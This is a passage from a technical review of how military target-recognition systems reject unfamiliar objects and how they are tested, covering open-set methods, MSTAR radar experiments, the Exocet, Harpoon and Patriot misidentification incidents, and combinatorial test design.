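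where λ, a different quantity from the λ in OpenMax, sets how much the outliers count. With three classes, an outlier with softmax scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 costs 2.40. The cost reaches its minimum of 1.10 when all three scores are one third. After training, developers still need a threshold, either on the softmax score or on another measure such as the Mahalanobis distance.

In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) added adversarial training, which finds a small change to each image's pixels that raises the training penalty, then trains the network on the changed image. This pushes the network towards features that small pixel differences don't disturb.

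Real outliers are not always available, so some researchers create artificial ones. In 2025, a team working with MSTAR images trained a recognizer on nine vehicle types, withheld the ZSU23 anti-aircraft gun, and built artificial unknowns by blending the features of two different known vehicles. The ordinary nine-class recognizer was right on 87.5% of all test images, though it could get none of the ZSU23 images right. One change, which packed the known classes more tightly, raised the share of ZSU23 images labelled unknown from 45% to 77%, but the recognizer also misclassified more of the known vehicles, and overall accuracy was 87.7%. A further training step raised overall accuracy to 90.3%. Because the researchers developed and tested the method with the same withheld vehicle, it may do worse on others.

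### How researchers score rejection

Most studies report the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate known from unknown objects across all possible thresholds. A fielded system uses only one threshold, so its users need to know how well the method works at that threshold.

The false acceptance rate at 95% known acceptance (FPR95) is the share of unknown objects a method accepts when testers set its threshold to accept 95% of known objects. *SASep* (2025), a paper on recognizing 3D shapes, uses this measure. Some papers instead report the share of unknown objects rejected at that threshold, so a rejection rate of 20% is the same as an FPR95 of 80%.

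Neither measure reflects whether an accepted object has the right label. A recognizer could separate known from unknown vehicles perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, and still confuse a T72 with a T62. *SmoothOperator* (2026) therefore uses the open-set classification rate (OSCR). At each threshold, testers plot the share of known objects that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown objects it accepts. The OSCR is the area under this curve. A recognizer with an AUROC of 100% that labels only 80% of known vehicles correctly has an OSCR of 80%. The military studies below mostly report AUROC, rejection rates and accuracy separately.

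### Withheld vehicles in visible and thermal images

Safaei and colleagues compared several rejection methods on the images of eight vehicle types described earlier, training on five types and withholding three each time. Their own method gives every known class a separate yes-or-no classifier, such as "T72 or not". Training on all the other vehicles as "no" examples would bias these classifiers towards "no", so each image updates only the classifier for its own class and the one for the most easily confused other class. In use, the main network picks the nearest known class, and the software rejects the object if that class's yes-or-no score is below 0.9.

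The table gives results for images from all the tested distances together. Accuracy treats the three withheld types as a single "unknown" class.

| Method | AUROC, visible | AUROC, thermal | Accuracy, visible | Accuracy, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 94.7% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 78.1% |
| Highest raw score | 91.7% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| OpenMax | 93.9% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
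| Yes-or-no classifiers | 94.9% | 92.9% | 86.3% | 86.4% |

The yes-or-no classifiers had a higher AUROC than the plain softmax score by 0.2 points on visible images and 0.9 on thermal ones, which is less than the variation of about 1 to 2 points between repeated runs. Their lead in accuracy was much larger, at 5.2 points on visible images and 8.3 on thermal ones. Some of that lead may come from where each method's threshold was set, which affects accuracy but not AUROC.

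OpenMax had a slightly lower AUROC than softmax overall. It did better on visible images at 3,000 metres (91.6% against 89.7%) but worse at 1,000 metres (94.7% against 96.1%). These differences are within the variation between runs, and three random choices of withheld types are too few to rank methods this close together.

All the methods in the table did much worse on CIFAR-10, the collection of small everyday photographs, where softmax reached an AUROC of 67.7% and the yes-or-no classifiers 73.6%. The vehicle test was probably easier because its known and unknown vehicles came from one collection photographed at set distances, and because the researchers cropped each vehicle out for the recognizer.

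### Withheld vehicles in radar images

Inkawhich and colleagues tested adversarial outlier exposure on SAMPLE, a set of ten vehicle types in which each real radar image has a computer-generated counterpart. They report that it nearly doubled their baseline's detection of unfamiliar inputs in key settings, and that it did especially well when the network trained only on computer-generated images. Geng and colleagues report in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* that the training outliers were 59,535 radar images of ships. The unfamiliar test inputs included withheld vehicles, but also handwritten digits and everyday photographs, and rejecting digits and photographs is weak evidence that the method would reject an unlisted tank.

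Geng and colleagues repeated the method with only 2,491 outliers (2,048 images of ships and 443 of military targets from their own small radar). They withheld one, two or three of the ten types and measured the share of unknown images rejected when 95% of known images were accepted. In these tests, 90% of the training images were computer-generated.

| Withheld from training | Unknown images rejected | Unknown images accepted as known |
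|---|---|---|
| M548 tracked truck | 19% | 81% |
| T72 tank | 23% | 77% |
| M548 and M35 trucks together | Nearly 100% | Almost none |

The M35 and M548 are the only trucks in the set, and the other vehicles are tanks, guns or armoured carriers. Geng and colleagues found that the network rejected trucks reliably only when it had been trained on neither. If the M35 stays in training, the network seems to mistake the M548 for a vehicle it knows. Adding a vehicle to the class list can therefore make the recognizer worse at rejecting similar ones. The paper numbers the vehicles inconsistently between sections, so the size of the spread is more certain than which vehicle had which figure.

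Real training images helped greatly. With three types withheld and at least half of the training images real, the AUROC exceeded 98% in every case. But the known test vehicles stood on the same kind of ground as in training. The researchers then chose three cases that had worked best and pasted five known vehicles onto other ground. The rejection rate fell from 99–100% to 21%, 67% and 54%.

This drop occurred because the pasting gave the known vehicles an unfamiliar background. Their scores moved towards those of the unknown vehicles, so a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of the known vehicles also accepted many unknowns. In the field, the threshold would already be set before the terrain changed, and keeping it would instead make the system reject known vehicles because of the new terrain.

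A detector can also respond to how an image was processed. Geng and colleagues tested the same five unknown MSTAR vehicles in two sets of images, one generated from raw radar data and the other downloaded from a personal blog with the ground partly erased. The downloaded images were easier to reject. Studies that take images of known and unknown vehicles from different sources may therefore overstate how well a method rejects unknown vehicles.

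### Why the results vary so much

Lee and Kim argue that the main weakness of these methods is the threshold. Developers usually tune it on a few unknown types, and it becomes less accurate on other types. But when Lee and Kim swapped the known and unknown MSTAR vehicles in their own demonstration, the best softmax threshold barely moved, and the errors rose because the two groups overlapped more.

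The effect of new unknowns depends on how developers chose the threshold. If they set it to accept 95% of known vehicles, the threshold doesn't depend on the unknowns, but the share of unknowns it accepts depends on them, as with the trucks. If they set it to minimize total errors, the best threshold also depends on how many unknown objects appear, which differs between theatres and even between roads. *SmoothOperator* leaves out a newer accuracy measure partly because the measure needs separate validation images to set a threshold, and that threshold may not match the actual boundary between known and unknown classes.

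Researchers sometimes describe a test's difficulty by its openness, which is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of the test's classes that are known. Openness is 29% when five of ten types are known and 5% when nine are. In the 2025 MSTAR experiments, every method lost accuracy as openness rose. In the field, nobody knows the total number of classes, so an army can't calculate the openness it faces. Openness also doesn't account for how closely unknown targets resemble known ones, which mattered most for the two trucks. Regmi (2026), in *Image based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, notes that the gap between a known and an unknown class can be as small as the gap between two known ones, and that most studies test only easier cases.

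The choice of sample outliers also affects the result. Geng and colleagues added 1,146 images of the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL131 lorry to their outliers. Average rejection rose by 4 points, and by much more for some withheld vehicles, but it fell by about 8 points for the ZSU23. The researchers suggest that outliers resembling the known vehicles can make it harder for the network to learn the boundary between known and unknown targets.

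The ranking of methods depends on the network. *Open Horizons* compared four rejection scores on ordinary photographs, using features from three pre-trained networks. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60.1% | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Energy | 64.6% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.1% | 49.1% | 87.7% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 52.6% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

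The Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than chance with two networks and nearly as well as any other score with the third. The energy score's AUROC was only 3 to 5 points higher than softmax's with all three networks, while switching from ResNet-50 to CLIP raised every score's AUROC by more than 22 points. The ranking of methods also varied between radar studies. Inkawhich and colleagues found that ODIN, a softmax score with a very high temperature, rejected withheld vehicles better than the Mahalanobis distance did. Geng and colleagues, who used more varied training images and different outliers, mostly found the reverse.

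Newer methods look much better than OpenMax on standard photograph tests. *SphOR* (2025) reports an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 69.5% for OpenMax and 94.5% for its own method. But it also lists two results for one of the simplest rules, which uses only the network's highest raw score: 67.7% from one earlier paper and 93.6% from another. The difference presumably comes from how the researchers trained their networks, so much of the apparent progress may be due to better recognizers rather than better rejection rules.

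### What the 2022 proof rules out

Some of this variation is unavoidable. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no training procedure can guarantee good detection of unfamiliar inputs in every situation. They call detection learnable if some procedure trained only on known classes can, with enough examples, get as close as desired to the best error rate its type of model can achieve, whatever unknown objects turn up.

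That guarantee is impossible if known and unknown objects can produce the same images. Suppose that from some angles an unlisted tank looks exactly like a T72. The recognizer should reject those images where the unlisted tank is common and accept them where it is absent. The training images contain only known vehicles, so they are the same in both places. A procedure that uses only those images therefore produces the same recognizer for both places, and it must be wrong in at least one.

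Even without such overlap, the guarantee fails for model families of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs. It is possible for sufficiently large networks if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, since a 64-by-64 image with 256 grey levels can take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ forms. But the guarantee applies as the training set grows without limit, so it is of little use to a developer with a few hundred photographs.

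The theorem allows for methods that work well in particular conditions. For example, a recognizer may reliably reject school buses but fail to reject an unlisted tank. The theorem rules out any general claim that a method will reject unknown objects if the claim makes no assumption about what those objects are.

### What reaches the operator

Even a good rejection method can leave an operator with mostly wrong reports when known targets are rare. Suppose a system examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are known targets and 950 are something else. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the known targets and 20% of the rest, it accepts about 48 known targets and 190 other objects. Only one in five accepted objects is a known target, and the system may mislabel some of those.

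The method is still useful. It rejects 760 of the 950 other objects, along with two or three known targets, while a closed-set recognizer that labelled everything would reject none. Those known targets are lost if nobody reviews the rejected objects.

An AUROC doesn't reveal this problem. If the scores of known and unknown objects follow bell curves of equal width, accepting 95% of known targets and 20% of other objects corresponds to an AUROC of about 96%, which is higher than any overall result in the table of visible and thermal tests. If the system accepted only 5% of other objects, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 99%, it would still accept as many of them as known targets. For nine in ten accepted objects to be known targets, it could accept only about 0.6% of other objects, or five out of 950.

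The same method looks far better in a balanced test. With 500 known targets and 500 other objects, it would accept 475 of the targets and 100 of the other objects, so 83% of the objects it accepted would be known targets.

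## Were rule-based seekers easier to test?

Rule-based seekers were easier to test in one respect. Engineers could read the rules and work out what kinds of object would mislead the weapon. They could not predict from the rules when such an object would turn up, and in three well-known accidents and incidents, weapons hit the wrong ship or aircraft while following their rules. The advantage also shrank when seekers used rules to interpret images. Radar recognizers built before deep learning accepted many vehicles that were not on their target lists.

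### How a rule-based seeker decides

A radar-guided anti-ship missile is a simple example. The launching aircraft gives the missile the target's position, and the missile flies most of the way there with its radar off. Near the expected position, the seeker switches on and applies a few tests to the echoes.

One test is the range gate. A radar pulse travels to an object and back at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 60 microseconds came from 9 kilometres away. A gate that accepts only delays between 50 and 70 microseconds ignores everything nearer than 7.5 kilometres or farther than 10.5. Another test compares the strength of each echo with a threshold, to separate ships from waves. If several echoes pass, a further rule may select the largest. Air-defence systems also use speed, altitude and direction of flight, which a radar can measure by tracking an object.

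Seekers and recognizers that form images can use template matching. The software compares the image with stored pictures of each target, for instance by averaging the squared differences between pixels. If three pixels are 9, 5 and 1 in a template and 8, 5 and 3 in the image, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 4, and their average is 1.67. The software reports the template with the smallest average, unless that average exceeds a limit.

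Engineers write all these thresholds and limits. A seeker that selects the largest echo inside its gate will home on whatever produces that echo, including a freighter or a cloud of chaff (metallized strips that reflect radar). It can't reject a freighter because it has no category for freighters.

### Deriving failures from the rules

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the standard way to turn such rules into a list of failures. Engineers go through a system part by part, ask how each part could produce a wrong result, trace the effect on the whole system, and judge how serious and how likely it is. They then decide whether to change the design, add a safeguard or accept the risk. Some entries for an imaginary radar-guided weapon might look like this:

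| Rule | What could go wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only echoes inside the range gate | The target leaves the gate and another ship enters it | The missile finds nothing, or homes on the other ship |
| Select the largest echo | A merchant ship near the target returns a larger echo | The missile homes on the merchant ship |
| Treat an aircraft that does not answer a radio query as possibly hostile | A friendly aircraft's transponder has broken down | The friendly aircraft meets one of the criteria for attack |

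Testers can then explore the rules in simulation. If a classifier uses five measured quantities, such as speed and altitude, and testers try ten values of each, there are 100,000 combinations, and a computer can run them all. Covering arrays, a method of choosing combinations, can reduce the number further. Testers then run trials against decoys to check whether the real seeker behaves as the simulation predicts.

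Alblas and colleagues write that engineers commonly apply FMEA to rule-based systems because somebody has explicitly defined how those systems behave. But parts of the method need rethinking for AI models, since nobody can test every possible input.

Engineers using FMEA usually consider one failure at a time, so they can overlook accidents caused by several failures together. A complete simulation shows which combinations of inputs satisfy the rules, but not how often friendly aircraft or merchant ships will produce those combinations in a war.

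### The Exocets that hit Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft launched two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British carrier group. Both hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and stores, and twelve of its crew died. The official Board of Inquiry file is open to visitors but not online, according to The National Archives' catalogue entry *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict*. This account therefore follows the website *Atlantic Conveyor*, an unofficial reconstruction based on research by Gordon Brooks, who plotted the positions of the ships and missiles and interviewed senior officers.

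Brooks concludes that the pilots aimed at the carrier HMS *Hermes*. The missiles switched on their radars about five miles from where *Hermes* had been. They may first have followed chaff from *Hermes* or a frigate, but they flew past it and apparently searched again. By then *Hermes* had turned bow-on to the missiles, which made its echo smaller. On the carrier's orders, *Atlantic Conveyor* was turning to a course of 040°, which placed it side-on to the missiles coming from 310°. It now returned a larger echo than *Hermes*, although *Hermes* was the larger ship. Witnesses on *Hermes* saw the missiles heading for its bows before they veered away.

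If the reconstruction is right, the outcome followed from a rule that favours large echoes. The British knew about this weakness and built tactics around it. On Ministry of Defence advice, their captains turned towards the missiles so that their ships would look small on radar, while the chaff was meant to look large. An opponent had thus worked out part of the Exocet's failure envelope, the conditions under which it is known to fail.

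Ease of testing is harder to judge. The Argentine pilots had practised against their own navy's British-built warships, but Brooks's account includes no trials with a merchant ship sailing beside a carrier. The evidence for the selection rule comes from British tactics and the missiles' path, not from the manufacturer. Even a tester who knew the rule exactly could not have predicted the order to steer 040°. Brooks suspects that somebody meant to order a turn of 40° to port, which would have put the ship on 130°.

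### The Harpoon that hit Jagvivek

On 12 December 1988, a US Navy jet fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile without an explosive warhead at a target ship during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile instead hit the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* and killed a crewman. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*, the Navy said the guidance system had locked onto the freighter. Another Los Angeles Times article, *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), adds that the jet launched the missile from beyond visual range of both ships. The Navy said it had fired close enough to the freighter's path for the missile to guide on the freighter.

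This also fits the written logic, since looking for a ship's echo near an expected position does not distinguish a target ship from a freighter. Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988) gives the freighter's length as 250 feet and the Los Angeles newspaper gives 550, so the press reports don't show whether the seeker chose the freighter because it returned the larger echo or because it came into view first.

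The range relied on the Navy's precautions to keep other ships away from the missile. The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean, issued a notice four days earlier and broadcast warnings by radio. A spokesman said it was standard practice to search the area thoroughly for ships and aircraft before firing. The freighter's captain said the range had given him a course to steer and had told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear of the danger area.

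Both sides gave their accounts before the Navy had finished its inquiry, so this report can't settle what caused the breakdown. Further tests of the seeker would probably not have prevented it, because the missile's behaviour was predictable and the freighter's presence depended on people and radio messages outside the weapon.

### The Patriot that shot down a Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters. Patriot's classification rules run in that computer rather than in a missile's seeker, but they are the same kind of rules.

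The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the factors. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began descending towards its base.

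The board found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to the crew, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery could send an encrypted IFF query but had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Published flight procedures had not taken the Patriot positions into account. The board named all of these as contributory factors.

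US military investigators blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted that a working IFF transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but it also held that the classification criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

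The failure therefore followed from a written rule, and tests had already revealed it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews two decades of Army assessments of how well Patriot suited its operators. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested that assumption. Evaluators often attributed poor results to isolated training problems, most of which the Army never addressed.

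The British board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley puts the time at under 10 seconds. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### Rules in a new setting

Rule-based systems can face unfamiliar conditions too. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's software and largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq. In 30 days Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 coalition sorties. The board noted that with so many flights, even very unlikely failures could result in shootdowns. Patriot's two fatal shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. At that rate, a trial with 500 friendly flights would have had only about a 2% chance of including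 one.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the engagement algorithms for Patriot's automatic mode had come from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft. Patriot worked in lower, more crowded airspace, where classification mistakes were much more likely. Hawley calls the algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

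The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, shows how separate rules can combine. After the Tornado was lost, units had put their launchers on standby so commanders could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the false missile's expected position, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed on the F/A-18.

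Each of these steps followed from a rule or a setting, and an engineer could have explained any of them in advance. The accident would not have happened without all of them, including a safety measure that units had only just introduced. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests of Patriot's software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

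### MSTAR: a recognizer built on models

The US military's Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR) tried in the 1990s to design a recognizer that could cope with unfamiliar conditions. Most researchers now know MSTAR for its radar images, but it aimed to build a working system for synthetic aperture radar. *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995) lists MSTAR's goals as recognizing large numbers of targets, including partly hidden targets and those with moved parts or varied equipment.

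The system had six modules. The first, focus of attention, picked out regions of the image that might contain a vehicle, and indexing suggested which vehicles to consider. The search module then proposed a hypothesis, such as a T72 facing north-east. The predict module used a model of the vehicle to calculate which features its radar image should have, such as bright peaks and the outline of the shadow. The extract module measured those features in the real image, and the match module scored how well the predicted and measured features agreed. The search module could then revise the hypothesis and repeat these steps.

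Ross and colleagues sorted everything that affects an image into three groups. Class factors are what the system tries to find out, such as the vehicle's type and orientation. Known factors, such as the depression angle, are available from the radar. Noise factors are everything else, including dents in the vehicle. A good feature changes a lot with the class factors, little with the noise factors, and predictably with the known ones.

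Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, argue that software relying on measured examples can handle only the situations in its library, while a predictive model can adjust to a new situation without retraining. For example, if the radar looks down at 45° instead of 15°, the predict module calculates what the vehicle should look like at 45°.

An unlisted vehicle has no model, so the system can recognize it as unlisted only if it matches every hypothesis poorly. An unlisted tank with a hull and turret like the T72's might match the T72 model fairly well, just as it might receive a high score from a modern network.

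### Standard and extended operating conditions

MSTAR's evaluators needed names for the ways in which a test could differ from the data behind a recognizer. Under **standard operating conditions**, test images closely resemble the training images, as in the standard MSTAR test described earlier. **Extended operating conditions** depart further from them. Keydel and colleagues describe these departures and their effects on a radar image, in addition to views from every side and a range of depression angles:

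| Extended operating condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| Squint angle | The radar looks forwards or backwards along its flight path instead of straight to the side |
| Articulation | The vehicle's movable parts are in another position, such as a turned turret |
| Configuration | The vehicle carries different equipment, such as extra fuel drums |
| Obscuration | Trees or other objects hide part of the vehicle, or their echoes fall on top of it |
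| Variation within a class | Two vehicles of the same type differ in build, wear or repair |

These labels let a tester change one condition at a time and see which one causes errors. Results in 1998 sensitivity experiments looked nearly perfect when test conditions stayed close to the training conditions. Modern networks' scores of about 99% on the standard test have the same weakness, because much older software already did well under those conditions.

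Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, describe three years of regular evaluations, independent of the programme's development work, which led them to concepts such as extensibility and scalability. In ordinary use, extensibility is how well a recognizer performs beyond the conditions its builders had data for, and scalability is how well it performs as the list of targets grows.

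The evaluators could read the programme's code, but they still had to measure these properties because its rules took in whole radar images. A rule such as "accept the vehicle if the match score exceeds a limit" is easy to read, but nobody can tell from it which lorries would pass. To find out, testers have to run the software on lorries and count how many it accepts.

### Confusers before deep learning

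Ross, Bryant and Zelnio (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, tested a recognizer that matched MSTAR images with stored targets by mean squared error. Software commonly declares a target whenever an object is close enough to a target model. The researchers added models of look-alike non-targets, or confusers, so that the software could also check whether the object was closer to a confuser model. They then added statistical models of how match scores are distributed for targets and for confusers.

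Models of confusers raised the AUROC from 88% to 94%. The researchers also tested with confusers that had no model in the library, which is closer to field use:

| Setting | Without the added models | With the added models |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected when 10% of the confusers cause false alarms | 40% | 65% |
| Confusers causing false alarms when 90% of the targets are detected | 50% | 35% |

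Without the added models, the recognizer accepted half of the unlisted confusers when set to find nine in ten targets. With the models, it still accepted more than a third. Geng and colleagues' network accepted a larger share of the withheld tracked trucks described earlier, but the two tests used different vehicles, thresholds and training images, so they don't show which generation of software handles unknown objects better.

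Confidence scores were also a problem in 2005. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the software's confidence estimates was 0.27 without the added models and 0.09 with them. This suggests that leaving non-targets out of the calculation can make the estimates poor, with or without a network.

Researchers also ran a form of withheld-class test before deep learning. In *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data* (2007), Patnaik and Casasent used filters, which are templates built from several training images to tolerate changes in a target's appearance. They kept all confusers and background clutter out of the training and validation data, so these appeared only in the test.

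### What readable rules made easier

Written rules helped most after something went wrong. The British board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones. A learned recognizer has no such written criteria for investigators to examine after an error. In the Air Force test that Major General Simpson described, for example, the cause of the errors is still unclear. Retraining to correct such errors can also change results on every other input.

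Correcting a rule can still create new errors. Patriot's broad criteria were based on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in the world, so they might have caught a type that nobody expected Iraq to have. Criteria fitted to Iraq's known missiles would have spared more friendly aircraft but could have missed an unexpected type. Designers of a learned recognizer face the same choice between accepting unfamiliar versions of a target and rejecting unfamiliar objects. With rules, engineers at least know which limit they are changing and can simulate the effect.

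Readable rules also help opponents, as the British response to the Exocet showed. They help testers only if somebody acts on the results. Tests revealed Patriot's misclassifications years before the Tornado was lost, so the weakness there was in how the Army responded to the findings.

The type of input may matter as much as whether the software learns. Testers can cover nearly the whole range of inputs to a classifier that uses five numbers, even if its thresholds were learned, but not to a hand-built template matcher that uses images. Alblas and colleagues' contrast therefore holds best between a seeker that measures a few properties of an echo and a network that processes a whole image. It is weaker for MSTAR-era recognizers, whose testers already had to choose a limited set of vehicles and conditions and hope that these resembled the ones the software would encounter in use.

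## How do testers probe behaviour on inputs nobody listed?

Testers cannot design a test around an input that nobody has thought of, but they can show a recognizer objects that its developers left out of training, combine familiar conditions in new ways, or let an independent team choose inputs the developers don't expect. Nearly all of these methods still start from somebody's list of possible changes. They differ in who writes the list and whether the developers see it before the test.

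### Withheld classes

In a withheld-class test, testers leave some object types in an existing image collection out of training and show them to the recognizer only during testing. The method needs no new images, which helps explain why so many of the experiments described so far used it. According to *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of software that recognizes human actions in video, nearly every study in that field also created its unknown classes by splitting one dataset. The studies used different scoring measures, so their results are hard to compare.

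Testers can take the unknown object types from the same dataset as the known ones or from a different one. *SHELS* (2022) treats the same-dataset test as harder, because known and unknown objects share many characteristics and the network has to learn finer differences. Testers of a target recognizer should therefore withhold some military vehicle types from training, including at least one closely related to a type that the network is trained on.

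Testing with only one choice of withheld types can mislead, as it did with the two trucks in the radar tests. Testers can repeat the test with different types withheld, but the number of training runs grows quickly. With ten vehicle types, it takes 10 runs to withhold each type in turn, 45 to withhold every pair, and 120 to withhold every group of three. The worst result matters as much as the average because an opponent's new vehicle may resemble the worst case.

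Careful testers also separate the types used for tuning from those used for the final score. With ten types, developers might train on six, use two to choose a method and a threshold, and keep two for the final score. If the network was pre-trained, its earlier training may have included a type that the developers withheld. Alblas and colleagues acknowledge that the vision-language models they used may have been trained on some of their public test images.

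Testers need separate scores for known and unknown objects. Suppose a test contains 400 images of known types and 100 of unknown types. One recognizer labels 340 known images correctly and rejects 70 unknown ones. Another labels 390 known images correctly and rejects only 20 unknown ones. Both are right on 410 of 500 images, or 82%, but the second accepts 80% of the unknown objects.

Testers should also check how a rejection method treats known objects in the same images. Kitware (2024), a US software company, trained a detector on eight object classes that did not include buoys, added a novelty score, and tested it on images with buoys. In one image, most objects from known classes also received high novelty scores. In a satellite image, the detector labelled a bus as a small car, but the novelty score was high, so an operator who saw both the label and the score would have been warned.

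The method's main weakness is that images of the withheld objects usually come from the same sensor, season and terrain as the training images, so the test isolates the effect of a new class but can't show how a recognizer handles a new class in a new place. It also covers only types that somebody has already photographed.

### Changing one condition at a time

In a factor sweep, such as the TNO occlusion test, testers change one condition in steps and hold everything else constant. This shows where accuracy begins to fall and how steeply, which gives one edge of the failure envelope.

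Sweeps that vary one condition at a time miss effects that appear only when conditions combine. In an Air Force master's thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, Higdon (2001) found that evaluators usually tested this way. He recommended factorial tests, which also vary the conditions together.

Suppose a recognizer detects 90% of vehicles in the open, 60% under camouflage and 60% behind an earth wall. Subtracting both losses predicts 30% for a camouflaged vehicle behind a wall. Logistic regression, the method Higdon recommends, works with odds instead. The odds of detection are 9:1 in the open and 1.5:1 in either condition, so each condition divides the odds by six. Dividing by six twice gives 0.25:1, a detection rate of 20%. The true rate could still be 5%, so testers have to try the combination. Higdon demonstrated the method's benefits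 on simulated performance data, which supports the statistical argument, but he didn't measure how strongly these factors interact in a real recognizer.

### Covering every pair

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. For example, 10 vehicles, 36 headings (one every 10°), 3 depression angles, 4 coverings and 5 backgrounds make 21,600 combinations.

A covering array is a much shorter list of tests in which every pair of values still appears at least once, so each vehicle appears at each heading, each covering appears on each background, and so on. The list needs at least 360 tests because there are 10 × 36 pairs of vehicle and heading, and each test can include only one.

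In this example, 360 tests are also enough. Testers can number the values of each condition from 0, so that vehicles run from 0 to 9 and headings from 0 to 35, and run one test for each pairing of vehicle and heading. The sum of those two numbers determines the other conditions. Its remainder after dividing by 3 gives the depression angle, by 4 the covering and by 5 the background. Vehicle 7 at heading 12 gives 19, so that test uses depression angle 1, covering 3 and background 4. Every pair of values from two different conditions then appears in at least one of the 360 tests.

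The argument for testing only pairs comes from ordinary software. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes that interactions between only a few parameters cause most software failures. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) criticizes one technique for handling only pairs, because inputs in real systems typically interact in much larger groups. An image recognizer could well fail on one vehicle only when that vehicle faces the camera in front of snow. The 360 tests include one in five of the 1,800 combinations of vehicle, heading and background, and covering them all would take at least 1,800 tests.

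Testers can apply the same idea to images they already have. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid value combinations that appear in a set. The example has 959 possible pairs, and each image contains 10 of them. A set that shows every vehicle at every heading, but only without camouflage, on grass and at one depression angle, still contains 501 pairs, or 52%. The measure counts every pair equally, regardless of how much it matters in the field.

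Set-difference coverage, a variant of combinatorial coverage, compares two sets of images, for example by counting the pairs of features that appear together in the test images but not in the training images. If the test images show netting on snow but the training images show netting and snow only separately, the comparison reveals the gap before anyone runs the recognizer. Studies of combinatorial coverage for deep learning have widely used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so the method's value for military images remains mostly unproven.

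Testers must also divide continuous quantities such as heading into steps, so they can miss a radar reflection that appears only between two tested headings. More importantly, the array combines only listed values. It can produce the first image of a T-90 under netting in snow, but not a vehicle, covering or kind of damage that nobody listed.

### Simulated and edited images

Testers can use software to create images of combinations of target and conditions that would be hard to photograph. They can compute a radar image from a model of a vehicle, or add snow, blur or a cover to a real photograph. He, Fu and Fu (2023), in a Chinese survey titled *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development*, describe such images as a useful supplement when real recordings don't cover enough working conditions.

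Simple edits to photographs can expose a large drop in accuracy. Alblas and colleagues altered photographs of dogs with motion blur, artificial snow or rain, or black areas, at strengths from 20% to 80%. A classifier that was right on 90% of the original photographs was right on 38% of the altered ones. The changes were often severe, and the random snow and rain were rough imitations of weather, so the 38% doesn't predict accuracy in a real snowstorm.

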